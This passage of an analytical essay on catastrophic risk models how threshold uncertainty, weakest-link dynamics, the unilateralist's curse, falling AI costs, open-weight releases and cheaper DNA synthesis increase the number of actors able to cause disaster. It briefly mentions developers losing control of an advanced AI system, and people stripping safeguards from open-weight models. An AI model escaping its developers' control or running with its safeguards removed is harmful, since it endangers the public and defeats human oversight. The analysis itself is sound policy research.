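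Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it lay between 140 and 160, all ten groups suffered the catastrophe. The share of students who gave what they had pledged fell from 80 per cent in the first version to 55 per cent in the second, and to 18 per cent when the range was 100 to 200.

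An error of 7 per cent either way was thus enough to wreck cooperation, though the exact figure depends on the prices in the game. Nobody can say nearly that precisely how capable an AI system would have to be before its developers lost control of it. If governments are as unsure of that threshold as the students were of theirs, each may think one more step is probably safe. The comparison is loose, because the students' chips added up, so a generous student could make up for a mean one, whereas no state can make up for another's release of a plague. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none.

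Other kinds of uncertainty can make restraint easier. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states are more willing to pause when they have moderate doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence, because they can't be confident that racing to build it would succeed.

### Problems that are not dilemmas

In *Catalytic cooperation*, the political scientist Hale (2018) thinks scholars too readily see free riding as the main obstacle to protecting the climate. Over two decades, many countries, cities and companies took costly action without any guarantee that others would follow. Hale points out that cutting emissions often brings a private benefit, such as cleaner local air. Costs also vary widely, and countries with plenty of hydropower, such as Sweden and Costa Rica, had already removed most of the carbon from their electricity. Early action can also make later action cheaper, so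 a few enthusiasts may eventually draw in states that would not have moved first. The difficulty in such cases is getting reluctant states to start.

Hale calls this "catalytic cooperation" and sees it in the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target, submits it to international review and is supposed to raise it every five years. Barrett has tested a similar design in a laboratory game. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the review led players to set higher collective goals and pledge more, but they contributed barely more than they would have without it. The game is a weak test of Hale's theory, though, because he expects costs and attitudes to change over years.

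His argument probably suits protective measures better than bans. A country that monitors its hospitals for new diseases benefits immediately, and its experience may make the next country's system cheaper. A country gains less for itself by giving up a weapon, and its restraint may even make the weapon more valuable to its rivals. A gradual process can also leave the most reluctant states until last, which is tolerable for carbon emissions but not for a weapon that one state could use to end civilization.

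### What the formula leaves out

Barrett's model treats all countries as alike, but real countries differ. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a leading state that decides how much effort to demand from its partners, knowing that some will refuse if it demands too much. A smaller leader forms a broader coalition than a very large one does, but its members contribute less. If power spreads as technology gets cheaper, treaties might gain members but require less of each one.

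Barrett also assumes that every country can see what the others do, and that there is always a next period in which to punish defection. A secret weapons programme violates the first assumption, and a global catastrophe would violate the second. Getting-Even works only if the defector survives to make amends and the other countries survive to benefit. States would have to detect and punish preparations for a catastrophic weapon before it was used, so even two countries might fail to keep an agreement that the formula allows.

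Finally, every player in the model is a state in full control of its territory. A real government might sincerely try to stop a cult or a lone biologist and fail. Threatening to punish the government could make it try harder but could not guarantee that it succeeds.

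## How risk grows with the number of capable actors

Olson and Barrett mostly assume that countries' efforts add up, so that one country can make up for another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer considered what happens when they do not. His best-known example, which Brooks examines in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each owner builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it pours over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful owner provides. If owner *i* builds to height *x*ᵢ, the protection *X* that everyone gets is, as Hirshleifer (1985) writes it in *From weakest-link to best-shot*,

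*X* = min *x*ᵢ.

Hirshleifer compared this weakest-link rule with two others. Under the *sum* rule, *X* is the total of everyone's efforts, and under the *best-shot* rule it is the largest single effort. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city's defences. The city might have one wall whose strength depends on the builders' total work (sum), a wall that attackers can cross at its lowest point (weakest link), or several walls of which only the highest matters (best shot).

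The rule determines whether extra people help or hurt. Suppose each owner builds a dike between one and three metres high, with every height in that range equally likely.

| Owners | Lowest dike, on average | Highest dike, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 m | 2.33 m |
| 10 | 1.18 m | 2.82 m |
| 100 | 1.02 m | 2.98 m |

Adding owners makes the island less safe if its safety depends on the lowest dike (a weakest-link system), and safer if it depends on the highest. But the number of owners matters only because their costs and benefits differ. Varian shows that if all owners have the same costs and benefits, a weakest-link system is as reliable with a thousand owners as with two.

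Preventing a catastrophe is a weakest-link problem whenever one capable actor could cause it alone, as in the "moderately easy bio-doom" that Bostrom imagines. His easy nukes scenario is less of a weakest-link problem, because stopping half of the bombers would save many cities.

When protection depends on the weakest link, there is at least little temptation to free ride, because an owner who skimps on his dike floods his own land. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports laboratory experiments in which people free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

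The remaining difficulty is trust, and it grows with the number of actors. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which building costs each of two owners 1 and brings each of them 2, but only if both build. Each does best by doing what the other does. Suppose there are more owners, and each is 95 per cent sure that any other will build, independently of the rest. Building is worth the cost with up to 13 others. With 14, the chance that they all build drops below half, and a sensible owner does not build. If each is 99 per cent sure of every other, the limit is 68 others. Treaty inspections can help by raising that confidence, even among states that all want the treaty to work. Matters are worse when each party knows only its own costs. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best outcome of a weakest-link game is then inefficient.

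Brooks objects that the island is a poor example because a worried owner can build a dike around all of his own land. If two people each own half of a square island, the dike would have to be as long as three sides of the island instead of two, but the owner would no longer depend on his neighbour. A country can try something similar against a disease by closing its borders, but it could not wall itself off from a nuclear winter.

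### How long a civilization would last

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turns the weakest-link problem into a forecast. Suppose *E* actors are each able to end civilization, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any given year. One actor refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*. If the actors are independent, all of them refrain for a year with probability (1 − *P*)ᴱ, and civilization survives *y* years with probability

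*S*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

The median survival time is the *y* at which this equals one half. Taking logarithms gives *y* = ln 2 / (−*E* ln(1 − *P*)). When *P* is small, −ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly *P*, so

median ≈ 0.7 / (*EP*).

The average survival time is slightly less than 1/(*EP*), so a thousandfold increase in the number of actors shortens it as much as a thousandfold increase in the danger from each. The following figures are illustrations, not estimates.

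| Capable actors | Yearly probability for each | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 77 years |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 0.00009% | 0.9% | 77 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00009% | 59% | 9 months |

Each actor in the second row is a hundred times safer than in the first, yet civilization lasts about a tenth as long. A world with 10,000 actors is as safe as the world with nine only if each actor has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year.

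Sotos focuses mainly on biotechnology. He uses data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people might have the means to end civilization. He concludes that the median survival time for human civilization is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about human psychology and society. By a rough calculation, if 100,000 people had the means, a median of a century would require the optimistic assumption that each has only about a one in 14 million chance of using them in a given year.

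In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Joshua Cooper had reached a bleaker conclusion without this model. Cooper tries to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. He argues that any species able to build rockets has computers that will soon let it reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos's model could explain the same silence. In the model, half of all civilizations survive one median lifetime, a quarter survive two, and only about one in 10²⁴ survives 80. This explanation requires that all civilizations develop advanced biotechnology before they spread to other stars, and that the danger stays the same for all 80 lifetimes.

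### Which way the assumptions lean

Treating the actors as independent makes the model too pessimistic if they would act together. Suppose the nine actors in the table are states that would use their weapons only in a general war, which all nine would join. Each state still has a 0.1 per cent chance of using its weapons in a given year, but the risk for the whole world is now also 0.1 per cent, and the median time to first use rises from 77 years to 693. Assuming independence cannot make the model much too optimistic. However the actors are connected, the yearly risk cannot exceed the sum of their individual risks, 0.9 per cent, and the risk from independent actors is already almost that high.

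A catastrophe that takes several attacks, however, is more likely if the attackers act together. If two attackers each have a 1 per cent chance of striking in a given year, the chance that both strike that year is one in 10,000 if they act independently and one in 100 if they always act together. Attacks may also inspire imitators. Bostrom expects that once somebody had destroyed a city with an easily made nuclear weapon, the idea would be familiar everywhere, which would raise *P* for everyone else.

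The model also holds *E* and *P* constant. If the nine actors doubled in number every ten years while *P* stayed the same, the median would fall from 77 years to about 27. If the total yearly risk instead halved every ten years, perhaps because policing improved or politics became calmer, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be only about one in eight. In the model, catastrophe is certain in the long run because the risk is assumed never to fall towards zero.

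Nobody knows *P*, and using an average estimate in the formula understates the chance of long survival. Suppose again that there are 10,000 actors, and that *P* is equally likely to be 0.002 per cent or zero, the latter because there is no cheap way to end civilization. The average is 0.001 per cent, for which the formula gives a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 50 years. The real chance is 50 per cent, because survival is almost impossible in the first case and certain in the second. Nielsen's doubts about whether such technologies exist therefore matter more to the forecast than moderate changes in *E*.

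Finally, *P* is the probability that an actor *causes* a catastrophe, which is easily confused with the probability that it tries. Groups that have sought mass-casualty weapons have often failed. If one attempt in ten succeeded, a median of 7 years until the first attempt would become about 70 years until the first catastrophe. Defences such as vaccines could lower every attacker's success rate and so offset a large increase in the number of actors. But a failed attacker may learn and try again, and an estimate based only on malice is too low because it omits accidents and honest mistakes. Because the sizes of these many corrections are uncertain, the formula is more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting a date.

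### Harm from people who mean well

Honest mistakes also become more likely as the number of capable actors grows. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of 20 advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. All 20 want what is best for the world, and each studies the matter separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms and releases the particles. The most optimistic country therefore decides the outcome for everyone, and the more countries there are, the more likely that country is to be badly wrong.

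Their model gives an initiative a true value *V*, which is negative if the initiative would do harm. Each of *N* agents estimates this value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Oliver and Marwell used the same formula to calculate the chance of finding one generous member.

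Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents, 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with 20. No agent in the model is selfish or biased towards action. If the agents all relied on the same flawed study, their errors would be less independent and extra agents would add less risk.

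Agents can correct for this without talking to each other, by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but if there are two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, only on one above 1. A majority vote among the agents also works well. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

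National laws can stop reckless individuals, but as Bostrom and colleagues point out, they may only move the problem from individuals to countries, because the most optimistic country will have the most permissive law. This is a reason for a treaty, but treaties have a similar problem. If every signatory has to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the most pessimistic state can block it. Suppose a treaty would benefit the world and each state independently has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The treaty would take effect 71 per cent of the time with two states, 21 per cent with nine and 3 per cent with 20. Drafters can avoid this by letting a treaty take effect before every state has ratified it, but the states that misjudged it would remain outside.

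In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions already deal with much of the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. Likewise, governments would probably negotiate for years before anyone deliberately cooled the planet. Armstrong expects the curse to be worst for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has had little chance to build such protections, and he thinks future AI will fit all three categories.

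The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the majority have done far more good than harm, and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor in the spread of weapons technology, since everyone understands the danger. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, though one of their examples counts against the post's claim about weapons. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and vowed to tell no one. But when war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

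### Free riders and people who want the harm

Extra actors add risk in different ways, which call for different remedies. Evidence may persuade someone who misjudges the danger, and incentives can change a free rider's behavior, but both may fail with someone who wants the catastrophe.

A great many actors who each gain from a slightly harmful act can together devastate civilization. Bostrom calls this a *Type-2b vulnerability*. He imagines an act that saves each person who does it a fraction of their yearly income, but destroys civilization if half the world's people do it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many. Nearly all of these people would prefer civilization to survive, so a reliable fine slightly larger than the saving should stop most of them, however many there are.

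Incentives also work for weakest-link problems, but they need careful design. Varian finds that making people pay for the losses caused by their system's failure is generally not enough. A better rule sets a standard of care and charges only those who fall below it. On Anarchia, the standard would be a minimum height for every dike. In a treaty, it might be a minimum level of security for dangerous laboratories, with penalties or help for states that fall short. As with Barrett's punishments, the penalties would have to come before any catastrophe.

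None of this works on a person who wants the island to flood. Varian also models a contest between a defender and an attacker, in which each weighs the burden of effort against the value of winning. If that burden is smaller for the defender relative to what he stands to gain, the attacker gives up and moderate defences are enough. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make the greatest effort he can. An attacker willing to give up everything, including his life, may have this advantage almost regardless of the penalty. Bostrom concludes that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were certain to be caught. But he also mentions extortionists, who want money and might abandon a plan that was unlikely to pay.

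When some people cannot be deterred, the risk depends heavily on how many people have the capability. If one person in a million would use a catastrophic weapon, a random group of 10,000 people able to use one has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one who would, and a random group of a million has a 63 per cent chance. This is why Bostrom is not very worried about a handful of actors being able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to.

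Screening can make the people who work in dangerous laboratories safer than a random sample of the population. Bostrom suggests checking applicants more closely while only specialists can use a new technology. Screening helps most when attackers are rare. Suppose it stops half of them. If one attacker would otherwise appear every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in a given year drops from 9.5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. If eight would otherwise appear every year on average, it drops only from 99.97 per cent to 98.2 per cent. At that rate, at least one attacker is still almost certain to get through, which for some technologies is enough to cause a catastrophe.

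## How fast AI capability gets cheaper, and who gains access

AI could add to the number of capable actors in two ways. A very advanced system might cause a catastrophe itself if its developers lost control of it, and a less advanced one might help an unskilled person use some other weapon. How many actors can get such a system depends on its cost, which varies with how they get it. An actor can train a model from scratch, pay to run an existing one, or copy somebody else's. Training a model usually costs far more than running one, and copying one can cost almost nothing.

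### Training a model

To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. The main expense is *compute*, the computing power that training or running a model takes. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two reasons why this expense falls. If a developer invests *i* dollars, the price of chips determines how many operations *f*ₕ(*i*) it can buy, and the quality of its methods determines the performance *p* that it gets from them:

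*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. *Algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, was faster. Between 2012 and 2022, it halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition result about every nine months. Together these trends would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The actual cost of training a model to classify 93 per cent of a standard set of images correctly fell at almost the same rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

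*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of algorithmic progress in language models, all of them a factor of roughly 3 or 4 a year. Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast followers catch up by tracking the least compute that models from 2023 to 2025 used to reach each level of capability. That minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the results are averaged. MIRI expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

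These ranges are wide because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used and a few models can determine a trend line. But even at the bottom of both ranges, a factor of 2 a year, the compute needed would fall about a thousandfold in ten years.

### Running a model

Someone who only wants to use a model can pay for each answer instead of training one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured how the price of an answer has changed, using five benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For various dates over the last three years, they calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on each.

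On average, the price of achieving a given score fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Coarser evidence suggests that prices have been falling at the average rate since late 2021.

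The price of a given level of AI capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. If some kind of AI assistance costs $1 million today, in two years it would cost about $5,900 at the average rate or about $45,000 at the 4.7-fold rate, and a wealthy individual could afford either.

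They estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as for compute and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. If these figures compare exponential rates, the price of sequencing has roughly halved every year. (Sequencing means reading DNA, and the price of writing it has changed differently.) The price of compute would have fallen by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so better chips can explain only a small part of the fall in the price of an answer.

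Smaller models explain more of it, since a model with fewer parameters generally needs less compute for each answer. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected test results for over 5,000 models that anyone can download. The model size needed for an average score of 35 per cent on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri focuses mainly on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, because people can increasingly run them on cheap hardware. In simulations, nearly all the harmful campaigns, including disinformation and voice-cloning fraud, needed no more than consumer-grade machines. Ordinary business and academic uses needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a great deal of legitimate work. These harms fall far short of a global catastrophe, but they show how little compute some misuse requires.

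### Copying a model

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download for free and run, without sharing the training costs its developer paid. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer cannot undo the release. People can redistribute the files, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

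How soon a capability becomes available in this way depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The lag in cyber skills seems slightly longer. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months.

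The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some developers may be tuning their models to the public questions. Companies may also have better closed models they haven't released, which would make the true lag longer. Still, all of these estimates are under a year.

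Anyone who downloads a model also needs a machine that can run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag was probably somewhat longer, because developers of small models often optimize them for particular benchmarks.

The largest open-weight models need much more hardware. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), reports that this model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters.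 Even at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 44 high-end gaming chips, which would cost roughly $100,000. A small company could afford that, but most individuals would have to rent the machines or pay someone else to run the model, which can be very cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

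A developer can also copy much of a closed model's ability without having its parameters, by training a weaker model on the stronger model's answers. This is called *distillation*, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with only 3 per cent of the training compute. Competitors can do it too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models.

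Distillation appeals most to companies that cannot match the leaders' budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It is uncertain how much of the gap distillation can close. Distillation also makes estimates of training costs harder to interpret. Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the recent progress to better training data, some of it written by other models. Part of what looks like cheaper training may therefore be copying, and followers might progress more slowly if the leaders stopped advancing or hid their models better.

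### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help leaders as well as followers. As training gets cheaper, actors with smaller budgets can reach a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. Any fixed budget also achieves more, which they call the *performance effect*.

Their diagram follows three actors with different budgets: a large investor such as a leading AI company, a "secondary actor" such as a smaller firm, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As costs fall, the large investor can, while the other two improve but still fall short. As costs fall further, the secondary actor reaches X, and later the individual does too. By the time the individual reaches it, the two richer actors are well beyond it. In a version of the diagram about dangerous capabilities, the large investor has already reached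 a more dangerous "Capability Y" by the time the secondary actor reaches X.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between the first developer's success and widespread access the "critical period". Governments can use it to prepare defences or slow the spread. Its length depends on how fast costs fall and on the gap between budgets. If the first developer spends *L*, a follower can spend *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the follower has to wait log(*L*/*B*)/log *r* years.

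| Yearly fall in training cost | Wait for a firm with $10 million | Wait for a person with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 16.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 5 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |

These waits apply only to actors who train their own models. If a company releases an equally good open-weight model after four months, the firm and the individual both wait four months, and then need only the means to run it. A single release can therefore widen access more than several years of falling costs, and any company with a good enough model can release it.

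The performance effect favours a treaty among a few parties, because the same few developers are the first to reach each new dangerous capability. If they all stopped short of Capability Y, nobody else could afford to reach it for a while. The access effect gradually undermines such a treaty. A treaty among large investors covers everyone who has Capability X when it is first reached, but only a small fraction of those who have it once costs have fallen far enough.

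The leaders' advantage also matters less if X is already enough for a catastrophe. Pilz and colleagues describe *performance ceilings*, levels beyond which further improvement has little practical use. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and followers could then catch up because the leaders had little room left to improve. Destruction may have such a ceiling, since a group that can already end civilization gains little from a better model. The leaders' better models would then help the rest of the world only if they were useful for defence.

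### From prices to numbers of actors

None of this gives the number of capable actors, which depends on how many can afford each price. Nobody has measured this for dangerous AI, but a simple model can illustrate it. Suppose the number of actors able to spend *x* dollars is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). A tenfold price cut then multiplies the number of actors by 10^*a*. If 20 actors can afford a capability at $1 billion, the number grows as follows when the price falls.

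| Price | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $100 million | 63 | 200 | 632 |
| $10 million | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| $1 million | 632 | 20,000 | 632,000 |

If the price fell tenfold a year, each row would come a year after the one above it. With *a* = 1, the median survival time in Sotos's formula would fall to a tenth at each step, if newcomers were exactly as dangerous as the first 20. The world has fewer than 200 states, so most of the additional actors in the lower rows would have to be companies, groups and individuals, which cannot be parties to a treaty.

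The assumed law surely doesn't hold everywhere. It includes everyone who could pay, but some of them may lack the skill or be unable to buy chips that only a few firms make. The real value of *a* also probably varies with the price, so a forecast based on one value could be wrong by a large factor after only two or three price cuts.

### Reasons to expect slower spread

The most advanced models are getting more expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and that of GPT-4 at up to $100 million in 2023. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, which includes running its models for customers, was $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture and methods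 of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4, so rivals have to rediscover the improvements, hire OpenAI's staff or wait for leaks.

Frontier models are getting more expensive to build even as old capabilities get cheaper. So if a catastrophe requires a model better than any that exists, very few companies will be able to build it first, and governments already know which ones they are. We can infer little from the rising cost of the frontier about how long their monopoly would last.

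*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) challenges the figures for training more directly. One widely cited estimate is that algorithmic progress made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed. The improvements they tested contributed a combined factor of less than 10, and they estimated that others in the literature would contribute less than another factor of 10. Together, these make small models less than 100 times more efficient, a gain of at most about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year in the original estimate.

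They think most of the rest came from innovations that help more as models get larger. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Developers with large budgets therefore gained much more from the switch than those with small budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that at one small, fixed amount of compute, efficiency has doubled about every 13 months, rather than every 8.

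If this is right, the waits in the first table are too short for individuals, because the leaders' methods may not work as well on a tiny budget. But the evidence is thin. The largest Transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes in its essay that the conclusions about modern models rest on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also leave out most of the gains from better data and from training after the initial stage, which may be where much of the recent progress happened. The finding also doesn't limit copying, since anyone who downloads a model gets the full benefit of the scale at which its developer trained it.

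The other weakness is that nearly all of these rates are based on test scores. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and they are a worse proxy for the ability to cause a catastrophe. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two that lead its index of general capability, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard it expects of an employee. A plan to cause mass death would probably involve many steps that no benchmark covers, some of them in a laboratory, and a mistake in any one might ruin it. The price of a correct exam answer could therefore fall a thousandfold without making the whole plan much cheaper.

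But benchmark prices could also make the danger look more distant than it is. They mostly track general-purpose models, and some dangerous abilities might come from specialized models that are cheap to train from the start. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. They worry that similar biological tools could help people develop weapons. There might never be a period when only a few large companies could afford to make such a tool.

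## Cheaper DNA synthesis, and the skills that money does not buy

Biotechnology is a useful test of whether falling prices increase the number of capable actors, because some of its prices have been falling for decades. Laboratories use *sequencing* to find the order of the chemical units, or bases, in DNA, and *synthesis* to make strands with an order they choose. Someone who wanted to misuse biology would mostly care about the price of synthesis.

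The biotechnology analyst Robert Carlson began collecting both prices in 2000 and has published them on his website, synthesis.cc (2022). The figures are rough because he got most of them by phoning people or searching journal articles and technical notes.

| Year | Reading, per base | Writing short strands, per base | Writing whole genes, per base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 5 cents | 15 cents | $4 |
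| 2006 | 0.075 cents | 10 cents | $1 |
| 2010 | 0.0003 cents | 7 cents | 35 cents |
| 2014 | 0.00016 cents | 6 cents | 15 cents |
| 2017 | (see below) | 5 cents | 2 cents |

Between 2003 and 2014, reading DNA became about 31,000 times cheaper, while synthesizing whole genes became only 27 times cheaper and synthesizing short strands 2.5 times cheaper. Carlson's price for reading then drops another thousandfold in 2015. He doesn't explain the drop, and he recommends the US National Human Genome Research Institute's figures for reading instead of his own. His price for whole genes fell from $25 a base in 1999 to 2 cents in 2017, or about 1.5-fold a year. By comparison, the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year.

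Carlson gives a commercial explanation for the slow fall. A customer needs to buy a piece of DNA only once, because it can in principle be copied billions of times. Demand has grown, but the price per base has fallen about as fast, so by his estimate the industry's total revenue hardly grew in the decade before 2022. Many suppliers sold below cost and went bankrupt. He warns that prices could sometimes rise, either because the survivors can't afford to keep losing money or because they have fewer competitors.

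Newer evidence points to a large fall in one part of the cost. Suppliers can now assemble genes from short strands made in tiny volumes on arrays. According to synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), industry estimates put the price of these strands at 0.001 to 0.1 cents a base, though Carlson finds the figure hard to determine. A finished gene costs more than the strands in it.

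By 2017, DNA may already have been cheap enough that its price no longer limited the number of capable actors. At Carlson's prices, 10,000 bases of made-to-order DNA, enough for about ten ordinary genes, cost $250,000 in 1999 and $200 in 2017. Nearly everyone outside well-funded laboratories was priced out in 1999, but almost anyone in a rich country can afford $200. Another tenfold cut would save the buyer $180 and add almost no new buyers. If the price of DNA had been the main barrier to biological weapons, that barrier would have disappeared about a decade ago.

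### From a few suppliers to many machines

For now, most people who want synthetic DNA order it from a company, which can review orders and refuse suspicious ones. A *benchtop synthesizer* lets them make it themselves. The think tank IFP (2024) describes these machines as about the size of a minifridge and able to make short strands. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, warns that the machines could disrupt the centralized market and its security practices.

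Benchtop DNA synthesizers that use chemical methods have existed since the 1980s, but they made strands of about 50 bases, and newer ones that use enzymes can make up to 120, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. A typical gene is about a thousand bases long, so the owner would still have to join many strands correctly to make one. IFP expects that future machines may be far more capable and easier to get.

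When laboratories order DNA from central suppliers, the countries that host those suppliers can supervise much of the world's synthetic DNA. If laboratories everywhere own synthesis machines instead, governments will have more parties to watch, and the countries that host the laboratories will have to take part as well. Manufacturers could build checks into each machine, which would leave some of the supervision to a few companies, but a machine can outlast its manufacturer or be resold.

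### How many people have the training

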